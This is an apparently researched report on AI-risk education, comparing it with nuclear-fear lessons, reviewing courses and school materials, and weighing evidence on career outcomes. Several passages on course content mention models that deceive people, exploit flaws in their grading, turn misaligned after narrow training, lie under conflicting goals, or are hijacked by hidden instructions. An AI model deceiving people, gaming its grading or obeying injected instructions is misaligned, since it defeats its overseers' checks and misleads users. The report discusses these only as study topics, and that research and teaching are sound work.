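Adults had similar arguments about children's fear of nuclear war. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and her colleagues asked American children what the world might be like when they grew up. The question didn't mention war or weapons, but many of the children brought up nuclear war. Around 1980, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack used a questionnaire to ask schoolchildren directly about nuclear matters, including whether nuclear developments had affected their plans to marry and have children. Many described fear and doubted they had a future.

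Escalona's evidence is more convincing because she did not prompt the children to mention nuclear war. Beardslee and Mack used schools that were willing to take part rather than a random sample, and their questionnaire may have frightened children who had never thought about the bomb. But the children in Escalona's study had not thought of nuclear war unaided either, since many American schools had spent the previous decade teaching pupils to shelter under their desks.

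In the 1980s, teaching about nuclear war spread in American schools. The country's largest teachers' union produced *Choices*, a unit for younger secondary pupils, with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned for arms control. Critics called the unit political indoctrination. Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn argued in *Terrorizing Children* (1985) that activist psychiatrists and teachers were creating the fear they claimed to have found. The child psychiatrist Robert Coles found that the children of well-off, politically active parents were much more preoccupied with nuclear war than working-class children were.

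The critics had a good point about the research and the politics of the lessons, but the timing does not support the claim that lessons created the fear. In an annual national survey of American high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose steeply between the mid-1970s and 1982, before *Choices* appeared. News about the arms race is a likelier cause. The survey can't show how the later lessons affected the pupils who took them, and Coles's observation suggests that parents had a strong influence.

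### What is known about fear of AI

Researchers know much less about how many young people are afraid of AI, or what they fear about it. Thriveworks' *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI* (2026) gives a figure for Americans in general, not for children. Thriveworks provides therapy, so it has a commercial interest in anxiety. The figure also doesn't distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of extinction.

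Fear for jobs is well documented among young adults. In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, most Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. The evidence on AI catastrophe mostly covers adults of all ages and measures belief rather than fear. *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report, cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence, but people can believe this without being afraid. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of schoolchildren about the two fears separately.

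Fears about jobs and fears about extinction call for different responses. A seventeen-year-old who worries that AI will replace illustrators can ask about other careers or find out what illustrators now do, but careers advice does not help a pupil who fears extinction.

Therapists' usual methods also work better for some fears than others. Thriveworks' therapists suggest keeping a journal and challenging negative thoughts. Challenging the thought helps if a pupil is certain that everyone will die next year, because nobody knows that. It helps less with the accurate thought that some leading researchers put the chance of extinction at one in ten.

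The September 2026 reporting on families was mostly about the fears of parents such as Molly Kinder, whose shock Shammas reported. Kalaycı described Liz Black, a writer living near Philadelphia, who had thought hard about climate change before having a child. When her son was born three and a half years ago, she had not thought about superintelligent computers, but now the fear keeps coming back. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to tell her representatives that she wanted AI development to stop. Kinder proposed a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk, which in Ojala's terms would be collective problem-focused coping.

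All the frightened people in Kalaycı's account are adults, so it can't show how many children are afraid. It does suggest that children could pick up fear from adults without any lesson. Earlier generations of parents had similar fears. In the forum post *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was right to have a child. The parent also notes that many groups in history have wrongly expected the world to end.

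### Whether lessons cause distress, by age

The effect of a lesson depends partly on whether pupils are already afraid, and the evidence on younger children's fear is mixed. In a Swedish survey from 2009, 70% of children and 38% of adolescents said they worried about climate change little or not at all. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* contrasts this with its own interviews in the Galápagos Islands, where 70% of participants expressed fear or worry. It also cites a Colorado study in which 82% of fifty children aged 10 to 12 expressed sadness, fear or anger about environmental problems. The Galápagos interviews took place 13 years after the Swedish survey, in a place where nature is unusually important. Interviews may also draw out feelings a child would not mention on a form.

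Most advice about AI for this age group concerns products. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk to your* (2026) recommends that adults talk with children about how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how they make children feel. Bernard and McNall believe that a 10-year-old lacks the context to tell a disagreement within the AI industry from the end of the world. They recommend helping children name a feeling before offering solutions, which they say calms a child faster than reassurance alone. They cite no evidence for either claim, but the one about context is plausible.

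A planned lesson on extinction could frighten many primary school children who had not thought about it, and nobody has shown a benefit that would justify this. But if a teacher refuses to discuss the subject with children who have already heard the warnings, they are left to cope with it alone. It therefore makes sense to answer their questions without introducing the topic to the whole class.

The evidence is less clear for the early secondary years. The climate lessons in North Carolina increased concern among pupils aged 10 to 14, as their designers intended, so lessons can make children of this age more worried. The researchers did not report whether the pupils slept badly or fell behind at school. In Italy, training teachers left secondary students feeling slightly less depressed and powerless about the climate, without a reported change in fear. Lessons can apparently reduce helplessness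 without making the danger seem smaller.

By 16, most young people in Hickman's survey were at least moderately worried about climate change, and the risk of human extinction from AI has been in the news since September. Students this age are therefore unlikely to hear of the danger for the first time in a lesson. The French climate workshop somewhat improved university students' mood, so a lesson that covers responses as well as dangers can leave older students feeling better. A careful AI lesson would probably make their existing fear more specific and perhaps easier to live with, although there are fewer proven remedies to teach than in a climate lesson.

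Average results could also hide harm to a few pupils. If 28 pupils in a class of 30 feel slightly calmer after a lesson and two can't sleep for a month, the class average may still improve. Pupils who already have an anxiety disorder are probably most at risk, but none of the climate trials reported results for them separately.

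## What AI risk courses and school materials contain

University courses on AI risk deal mainly with AI systems that do things nobody wanted, while school lessons on "AI safety" focus on what people do with AI, such as spreading fake pictures or giving away personal data. A pupil could take all of these school lessons without discussing whether people might lose control of AI, the question that frightened parents in September.

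Courses and lessons also differ in whether students read anyone who doubts the danger, whether they see probabilities, what work they do, and how often the material is updated.

### Computer science at Harvard

The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. In *Call for suggestions*, written while planning the course, he hoped to cover risks from malfunction and bias to arms races and loss of control. The syllabus, *CS 2881R* (2025), had 13 weekly sessions. Many were technical, covering how companies train language models, how attackers bypass safeguards, and why models deceive people or exploit flaws in their grading. Others dealt with economics, warfare and surveillance, and emotional reliance on chatbots, but no session was devoted solely to bias.

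In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak required applicants to Harvard's AI safety course to reproduce a version of a study of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. He offered to refund up to $40 of their computing costs. During the term, groups of students presented further experiments, including one meant to show that a model lies when given an impossible task or conflicting objectives. The final projects listed on *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) included a study of how one model can pick up another's preference for owls from lists of numbers.

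Students who have made a model misbehave don't have to rely on a company's claim that models do this. An experiment designed to make a model lie shows that it can lie, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, and provides little evidence about whether a future system could take over.

Barak's introduction sketched nine futures, from stagnation to utopia to extinction, and quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years. He also warned that forecasters get things wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had given AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI reached that standard in time.

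The other numbers in the introduction are less carefully sourced. A chart shows economic growth and life expectancy in each future, using figures from OpenAI's model o3. In the catastrophic one, for example, the economy shrinks by 30% and life expectancy falls by 30 years. Barak said plainly that these figures were illustrative and that the people he cited had not predicted them. They still look like forecasts, and a student who misses the caveat could easily quote them that way.

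The reading list included little work by sceptics. For the session on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, all four required readings were by researchers who take the possibility of very rapid progress seriously. The main dissent, Julian Schrittwieser's 2020 essay "The Case Against the Singularity", was optional. The same list included his 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", so he may have changed his mind.

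The course changes a good deal from year to year. According to lecture notes posted by Barak (2026), recursive self-improvement moved from the sixth session to the fourth in autumn 2026. One of the guests was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting that AI could escape human control within a few years. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke in both years. His topic changed from attacks on AI models in 2025 to AI's ability to attack computer systems in 2026, which was sensible after that summer's hacks.

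### Three camps at Harvard Law School

Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a course taught that spring, centres on the disagreement among three groups that shape public debate about AI. Accelerationists expect AI to improve human life dramatically, and safetyists worry about catastrophe. Skeptics doubt that AI will transform the world and want more attention to existing problems such as bias. Guests argue for each view, and students examine its assumptions before proposing their own laws, standards or institutions.

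This suits an open question better than a reading list that makes the doubters' work optional. But, like a debate between two speakers, it leaves out people who don't fit either side. Barak's introduction cites an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for its utopia, and Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction came from the same company. A student who has to choose between accelerationist and safetyist may not notice that one person can hold both views.

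The scheme also leaves out people who think AI is useful and fairly ordinary. Curl, in *AI Policy and the Legal System*, a set of slides from Harvard Law School, added a fourth group for them by asking both whether AI is good or bad and whether it has a precedent. These "normalists" compare AI with the internet. Curl cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that a technology's effects depend on how it spreads through society and not just on its invention. The essay would be a good text for a computer science course because it responds directly to the forecasts of superintelligence, whereas critics who say that bias matters more have not shown that the forecasts are wrong.

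The names of the groups matter too. A September headline in Harvard Law Today about a Harvard Law course, *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026), used "alarmist" for the people who worry. The word implies that their fear is exaggerated, but students are supposed to work out whether it is.

### Seven weeks in Japan

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a much cheaper course at a Japanese science and engineering university. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference. The 35 students, mostly postgraduates, met for three and a half hours every Wednesday morning.

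The first two weeks covered machine learning, and the third introduced alignment. In the fifth and sixth weeks, students studied testing, governance and two ways that training can fail. The designers may reward the wrong goal, or they may reward the right one and the model may learn something else. Guests gave three talks, including one on corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

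Students worked in groups and wrote no code. Each group chose a risk, identified who could be harmed, proposed a test for it and argued for a remedy. The presentation and report made up half the grade. The midterm was a smaller version, in which a group might sketch a way to measure a chatbot's tendency to invent facts. This is good practice in connecting a worry to evidence, but it is less suited to forecasts that people can't yet test.

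Tan and colleagues justified the course with a survey of curricula. They found that leading courses abroad tend to explain how AI works, then introduce safety concepts, then have students test systems, while Japanese courses focus more on ethics and AI literacy. The contrast is plausible but is based on six foreign examples and three Japanese ones, which they call illustrative. Their account is also inconsistent, because they write that the foreign courses all include at least some technical safety practice but rate two of the six, at Princeton and MIT, as "limited" in their table. They also cite a 2021 survey in which unemployment was by far the most common moral concern about AI among Japanese students, at 58%, but none of the course's seven weeks is about jobs.

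At the end of the course the university sent students an anonymous questionnaire, and 19 of the 35 answered.

| Question | Positive answers | Lowest possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned machine learning fundamentals | 16 | 2 |
| Learned the range of applications | 16 | 2 |
| Learned ethics and safety reasoning | 16 | 2 |
| Took an active part | 15 | 2 |
| Satisfied with the course | 16 | 1 |

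Tan and colleagues concluded that the course worked as intended for most students. That is true of the 16 who replied, but they were less than half of the class. The researchers acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer and that, without a test before and after, the survey can't show what the course caused. They are less cautious in suggesting that mixing safety with machine learning helped, on the grounds that students felt equally confident about both. Students who liked the course may have given high marks to everything.

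The written comments are more informative. Some students wanted coding, others fewer guest lectures and more time for discussion. For the next version, Tan and colleagues proposed fewer talks and short demonstrations by the instructor, such as a hidden instruction that hijacks a chatbot. One of the seven groups turned its project into a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, another AI conference, which is impressive for seven weeks.

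### Courses for people who want to work on the problem

BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic organisation, runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours. Most people start with AGI Strategy (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities) and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. BlueDot also has a 90-minute course for newcomers. It says its purpose is to build a workforce to protect humanity, advertises the share of graduates who find relevant jobs, and offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to change careers.

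This material is professional training for people who chose it because they already think the danger from AI is worth their time, so it can reasonably assume that the danger matters. Using it in a compulsory lesson for fifteen-year-olds would be harder to defend, because the size of the danger is an open question.

However, these courses share material. The suggested reading for *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at Fields Academy in Toronto, includes Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* and notes from Barak's course. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that both campaigns and does research. A teacher who borrows from several courses may therefore be drawing on the same small group of people each time.

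Student groups can revise their courses every term, but a new version may contain little new material. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no homework. Between spring and summer, the group renamed the unit "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" to "Trends & Timelines", but the unit's description in the summer version, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), is identical to the spring one.

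### "AI safety" for eleven-year-olds

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide AI safety* is part of Experience AI, a free programme that the British charity developed with Google DeepMind. It has three sessions for pupils aged 11 to 14, on personal data, media literacy and using AI tools responsibly. Teachers need no technical background, and pupils can do the activities without computers. Pupils search a fictional platform's terms and conditions to find out what it does with their data, decide whether to share, check or ignore invented news, and make posters of their own rules for using AI.

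These lessons are useful on present harms, and they put some of the responsibility on companies. Pupils list what they expect of developers, and one discussion question is about what safeguards organisations should put in place. But the lessons cover less than the title suggests. The guide cites the UK AI Safety Institute on risks to individuals, organisations and nations, then deals almost entirely with risks to individuals.

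One of the videos also tells pupils that AI models "do not think or have motives of their own". This is a helpful warning for a child who treats a chatbot as a friend, but it is too confident as a general statement, since philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what counts as thinking or as a motive. It could also mislead pupils, because some models exploit flaws in how they are graded and so do things their makers did not want. A pupil who learns at 12 that software has no motives may dismiss the argument about loss of control at 16 before hearing it. The guide could say that chatbots are not people and leave open whether they think or have motives.

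### Lessons about extinction

Some teachers' materials cover the danger of people losing control of AI. *Lesson Plan*, from Ann Michaelsen's website, starts from a Guardian article in which experts urged AI companies to calculate the odds of this happening. Scientists made a similar calculation before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they estimated the chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, wants an equivalent figure for AI, called the Compton constant. Pupils discuss whether anyone could calculate such a number, how the media frame the danger and whether governments should require the calculation. They then write an essay with at least one counterargument.

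The discussion questions are good, but the reading doesn't support them. The plan promises a diversity of perspectives, yet two of the three supplementary readings cover the same call or Tegmark's related work, and the third is a general collection of AI news. An essay prompt mentions "AI skeptics" without naming any. One essay title asks whether fear of AI is justified "or a barrier to innovation", though it could be both.

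TOKresource's *Existential Threats* is a lesson for Theory of Knowledge, a course on how we know things, which older pupils take as part of the International Baccalaureate. Groups get strips of paper naming threats to humanity, including nuclear destruction, an asteroid, an alien encounter and an "AI singularity", and rank them by seriousness. The lesson leaves "seriousness" undefined so that pupils will argue about it. They soon have to decide whether the swelling of the sun, which is certain but several billion years away, is more serious than a disaster that may or may not happen this century.

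The exercise gives no probabilities or dates, so pupils rank the threats mostly by what they have already heard. It also requires them to reach consensus, which is odd because experts can't agree on the question. The material is also dated. It tells teachers that AI surpassing people in many abilities is "not on the horizon yet", which many researchers would now reject.

### What England plans to teach

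England is about to make some teaching about AI compulsory. On 29 November, the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) announced new content on spotting misinformation, understanding bias and recognising how algorithms and AI-generated material shape what people see. Schools will teach it throughout Key Stages 1 to 4, roughly ages 5 to 16. A broader computing GCSE, the exam taken at about 16, will include practical work with data and AI.

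The plan is still a draft and doesn't apply to the rest of Britain. The public can comment on it until 7 February 2027 (*Education for all*, 2026). According to *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026), the department expects to publish the final curriculum in summer 2027, for teaching from September 2028, and will phase in the new GCSEs from September 2029.

The announcements don't mention loss of control over AI. Citizenship lessons may be a place to teach it, since the subject becomes compulsory from primary school, will include climate change and is meant to teach pupils to discuss issues respectfully. The timetable is a reason to keep details of what AI can do out of the statutory text, because anything written this winter will be nearly two years old before a teacher uses it. Ministers also call this a once-in-a-generation reform, so the text may go unrevised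 for many years.

| | Main risks | Sceptics | Probabilities | Students' work | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard computer science | Deception, misuse, security, economic change, war | Optional reading | Yes | Experiments and research | Yearly |
| Harvard Law | Catastrophe, bias | Guest speakers | Not stated | Discussion, policy proposals, optional paper | Not stated |
| Japanese course | Unreliable answers, attacks, misalignment | None named | None | Plans for testing a risk | Changes planned after feedback |
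| Experience AI | Privacy, misinformation, careless use | None named | None | Games, posters, discussion | Not stated |
| Guardian lesson plan | Loss of control | Mentioned, none named | Discussed, no figures | Reading, discussion, essay | Not stated |
| Theory of Knowledge lesson | Extinction from many causes | None named | None | Ranking threats | Partly out of date |
| England's draft plan | Misinformation, bias | Not stated | Not stated | Not settled | Rare |

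### Who pays and who teaches

Barak works for OpenAI as well as Harvard. In his 2025 syllabus, he discloses this as a potential conflict of interest, invites worried students to contact him or the university, and encourages students to use several companies' models. He says he would count it a success if graduates went to work on safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors. Of the ten guest lecturers named in the syllabus, four worked for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study AI safety independently.

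The case for inviting speakers from AI companies is that the companies have much of the expertise. Outsiders can't examine the strongest models as closely as the people who train them, and much of the evidence that models game their grading comes from the companies' own reports. Without company speakers, students would learn less about the danger. Several of these guests study how models go wrong, and they did not come to reassure anyone.

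This defence works best for technical sessions. OpenAI employees also gave the 2025 sessions on content policy and the economic effects of AI, subjects that people outside the company also know well. In 2026 Barak had two academics, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, give the economics session, which shows that he had alternatives to company speakers. Company speakers are also more likely to discuss how to build advanced AI safely than whether to build it at all. None of the 13 sessions in 2025 had a title about whether to build it, the question that Coxon's resignation put in the news.

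Companies also provide tools for courses. The AI company Thinking Machines gave students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) access to Tinker, its tool for training models. The course page states that sponsors do not influence content or grading. That may well be true, and few departments could pay for model training themselves, but students still learn to use one company's product.

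School materials need more scrutiny than university courses because pupils are younger, have to attend, and often have teachers who can't correct mistakes in the materials. If an oil company pays for a climate lesson, the teacher can guess that the lesson might play down the effect of burning oil, and can check for that. An AI company's bias is harder to guess, because the company may gain from alarm about AI as well as from reassurance.

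Google DeepMind's involvement in Experience AI does not prove that the lessons are biased, and their attention to privacy does little to flatter technology companies. Any bias is more likely to be in what the lessons assume. A company can sponsor an excellent lesson on using its product responsibly that leaves out the alternatives. One Experience AI objective is for pupils to choose AI tools that might help them with a task, but no objective is for them to decide when not to use AI.

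Campaigners also have an interest in what pupils believe, because an organisation that recruits people to prevent a catastrophe needs them to think one is possible. Its staff may be as sincere as Anthropic's. Telling pupils who wrote a lesson is fair but, as with the Chinese textbooks, may not protect them much. Having authors with different interests, or at least one author with less to gain, would help more.

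According to Computing at School's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (2026), the government asked BCS, the professional body for computing, to lead the drafting of England's computing curriculum. BCS does not sell a chatbot, though some of its members presumably work for AI companies.

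## What is known about the effects of AI risk courses

Most evidence about the effects of AI risk courses comes from the students who took them or the organisations that run them. It covers students' satisfaction and careers much better than what they learn or whether the subject frightens them, which is what a headteacher deciding whether to teach it would mostly want to know.

### What Harvard's students thought

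Boaz Barak's graduate course had 65 students in autumn 2025. In Harvard's evaluation (2025), 44 of them answered at least some questions. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with the department's average of 3.99.

If the 30 students who gave no overall rating had given an average of about 3.5, Barak's course would have scored no better than the rest of the department. Other courses are presumably missing some ratings too, so his was probably more popular than most. But students can rate a course highly without learning much from it. These students were also keen to begin with, since they had to complete a coding assignment to get in.

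The sharpest criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student who wrote this wanted more whole-class debate and more encouragement to question guest speakers. They also thought that putting almost every session on YouTube kept discussion tame. The same wording appears in more than one part of the form, so this is probably one person's view. Of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics, 27 felt comfortable expressing their views. However, students who share a course's assumptions have little reason to feel uncomfortable. The complaint is also consistent with the reading list, which made the main sceptical essay optional.

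Students finished the course with different opinions about how dangerous AI is. One wrote that they had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI" and to approach it with cautious optimism. Another now considered AI safety the world's most important problem. A third took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still regarded AI as a normal technology, whose likely harms were job losses, scams and cyberattacks. Varied conclusions are a good sign when the question is open, but only about a dozen students commented, and the form did not record what they had thought before the course. None described being distressed by the course, but they were not asked about this.

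Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and one chose "not at all". The question did not cover how their plans had changed, so a student who decided to work on AI safety could have given the same answer as one who decided against it because of the course.

### Surveys before and after a course

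Asking students the same questions at the start and end of a course measures its effects better than asking whether they liked it. In *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (2025), Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari did this with a graduate machine-learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. The course covered fairness, privacy and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. In one project, students built a system to detect depression from speech, then checked it for bias and for leaks of personal information.

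In the survey, students rated 28 statements about AI ethics, such as whether people should always review an AI's decisions, on a scale from −3 to +3. They also wrote short essays about three imaginary systems, one of which sorted job applicants by their CVs. The researchers scored how deeply each essay discussed an ethical issue, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an analysis of the trade-offs.

None of the four attitude scales formed from the ratings changed significantly. On the scale for concern about ethical design, students started at 2.49 out of 3, so they had little room to rise. In their essays, students raised about as many issues as before but explained them slightly better, and the depth score rose from 1.40 to 1.60.

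This is roughly what a teacher should hope for on an open question. The attitude scores were also almost unrelated to the depth of the essays. Researchers who used only the rating scales would have concluded that the course had no effect.

The improvement is small, though, and the course may not have caused it. Only 33 students answered both times, and there was no comparison group, so another term of graduate school might have had the same effect. Jayapal and colleagues could not tell whether students had used AI to write their essays. They also disagreed so often about how to score discussions of fairness, one of the course's main subjects, that they left those scores out. They don't say whether the scorers knew which essays came from the end of the course.

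*'The World of AI'* (Siddharth, Prince and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger gains from a course for first-year engineers at Plaksha University in India. The 168 students spent 14 weeks on AI's effects on the environment, society and work, and their average score for proposing solutions to problems with AI rose from 5.0 to 9.0 out of 10. But the first score came from each student's answers to a survey, and the second came from an outside evaluator's marks for a group presentation. The students may have learned a lot, but scores from two different tests can't show how much.

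The same study asked students at the end how well the course had helped them overcome fears of losing jobs to AI. This question assumes that they had been afraid and that the course had helped, so the answers are weaker evidence of a change in fear than measurements taken at the start and end of the course would be.

Neither course concentrated on loss of control, so both studies are evidence about teaching AI ethics. A course about extinction could affect students quite differently.

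### Counting the people who entered the field

Organisations that train AI safety researchers usually judge themselves by what their graduates do next. BlueDot Impact published unusually detailed figures for its 2022 AI alignment course, which offered places to 342 people. Staff estimated from the application forms that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they surveyed the students and searched for them online, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full time.

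That is an increase of 105 people, but 85 of them had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot claimed only to have helped those 85 start sooner or do better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. The cost of each additional worker depends on how many of the 105 moves the course caused.

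| Moves the course caused | Gain in share working on AI safety | Cost per additional worker |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 31 points | about £1,400 |
| The 20 without such plans | 6 points | about £7,500 |
| Half of those 20 | 3 points | about £15,000 |

The first row is not believable. It would mean nobody who applied to an AI safety course hoping for an AI safety career would have found one without the course. It would also make the course almost 900 times as effective, per student, at starting AI safety careers as the evolution lessons in Arold's study were at producing life scientists.

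The second row is more plausible, but it isn't a minimum. Some of the 20 might have changed their plans because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. BlueDot also did not know in 2022 who was attending each session or doing the reading, so a few of the people counted as successes may have hardly taken the course. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, paid an outside firm, Arb Research, to assess its results. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from three camps. After the camp, 21 of them published work on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who might have changed direction because of the camp.

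Arb Research also surveyed participants from every camp. Only 24 replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the camp recruited 1.6% of all participants, compared with 21% or 8% under other assumptions. The firm settled on an estimate of 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Its assessors said they had expected to find almost no real changes of direction and were surprised by several clear ones.

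The best-known programme is MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. In its 2024 survey of alumni, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. But only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. If none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, the share of all eligible alumni would be about 36%. The true figure is probably between 36% and 78%.

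In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without a stipend. People willing to work full time without pay would probably have looked for another way into the field if MATS had rejected them. Among alumni with publications, 78% said their work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many alumni chose "possibly".

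A later survey in 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and recommended treating the results as an upper limit on its impact. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of each group working at AI safety organisations: 83% to 100% in its table, but "50–80%+" in its summary. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

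The results also depend on what counts as working in AI safety. In the most recent group in the 2025 table, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI laboratory, so most people must have counted as both. The 2024 report mentions two alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, doing the kind of work Jacob Coxon resigned from. Someone who thinks the laboratories should slow down might count those two as failures.

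Even a real change of career may not add anyone to the field, because the graduate may get a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. Asked how MATS had helped them, 30 alumni in the 2025 survey named a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor, both of which help a person beat other applicants. Another 32 said they had gained skills, which could make their work better. MATS has interviewed people at AI safety organisations about the talent they need, but describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Finding out whether good candidates are scarce would take data on how long vacancies stay open.

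### Students are changing their plans anyway

AI is changing what students study and where they hope to work, whether or not they take a course about its risks. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 survey of 3,801 American students, 16% of whom had already changed their major or field of study because of AI's potential impact. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% of students in the same survey had given at least a fair amount of thought to making such a change.

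The figure was highest among the students most likely to take an AI risk course. According to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*, 70% of technology students had seriously considered changing majors, compared with 34% in both health care and the natural sciences. So if half of a computer science class revises its plans during a term on AI safety, the course may not be the cause. Harvard's students answered questions about their plans only about two months after the Gallup survey.

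Later evidence is consistent with this. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey. The one-in-three figure is not comparable with Gallup's 16%, because changing a career plan is easier than changing a degree.

These surveys can make students sound more desperate than they are. *As AI Changes How Students Approach College, Old Challenges Persist* (Flaherty, 2026) found that interest in the subject was still one of the main reasons for choosing a major among 5,034 undergraduates. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) found that 84% of students at Dartmouth College expected AI to change jobs in their field rather than eliminate them. Dartmouth is highly selective, and its students may have better reasons for confidence than most. In a national sample that the college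 surveyed in September, 55% of students thought strong AI skills would be important for their careers, compared with 74% at Dartmouth (Dartmouth, 2026).

There is much less evidence on whether students are leaving university because of AI. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) found that a third of enrolled American adults had considered withdrawing in the previous six months, but the most common reasons were stress and mental health, followed by cost. Huxiu's *模型一代* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, draws on interviews with more than thirty students, teachers and AI workers. One doctoral student in AI said that the dropout rate among people around them had risen from 30% to nearly 50%. The article also describes its author's former roommate, who left an American doctorate this year for a Silicon Valley job paying over a million dollars a year. These are stories about a few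 very employable people, and there seems to be no national figure for departures because of AI.

The growth of AI could bias data on graduates' careers in either direction. News about AI may lead some graduates into safety work, and they would then be wrongly counted as the course's successes. High salaries may draw others into building AI products, which would make a good course look ineffective. Separating the course's effect from these influences requires a comparison group.

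### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 programmes that train people for the field, including BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group of any kind. Only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their career claims, and none had announced in advance which outcomes it would measure. The auditor estimated that funders had put at least $70 million into such programmes.

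The auditor particularly criticised BlueDot's current claim that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programmes, was the most open. It published Arb's assessment in full, including the 1.6% figure.

A member of MATS's staff replied that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. They added that richer programmes had less need to convince anyone, and that one large funder had already investigated MATS in detail but hadn't published the results. An unpublished investigation may reassure the funder, but it doesn't help applicants choose between programmes or other organisations learn from MATS.

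The auditor proposed looking up what happened to applicants whom a programme had already rejected. Some readers of the audit suggested choosing fellows by lottery from among the best applicants. The MATS employee objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so even one weaker group of fellows could be damaging. Mentors also volunteer their time and want to pick whom they work with. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to the auditor's proposal.

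ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, costs and caveats. ML4Good said it would try to add a comparison group for its next intake.

Some graduates of these programmes now do important research, but the audit shows that outsiders have no good way to tell how much of that research the programmes caused. This is not evidence that the programmes fail, since many are small and have nobody trained in evaluation.

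### What admission scores could reveal

Most of these programmes score their applicants, so researchers could use the scores for a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above an admission cut-off with people just below it. If the cut-off is 70 out of 100, an applicant admitted with 71 is hardly different from one rejected with 69.

Suppose a programme looks up all its applicants 18 months later and finds the following pattern. All the numbers are invented.

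| Application score | Offered a place | Working in AI safety 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 10% |
| 60 | No | 15% |
| Just under 70 | No | 20% |
| 70 | Yes | 32% |
| 80 | Yes | 37% |
| 90 | Yes | 42% |

Better applicants are more likely to enter the field whether or not they get a place, so the share rises steadily with the score. At the cut-off it also jumps by 12 points. Researchers estimate the jump by fitting an equation:

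share = 20 + 0.5 × (score − 70) + 12 × place

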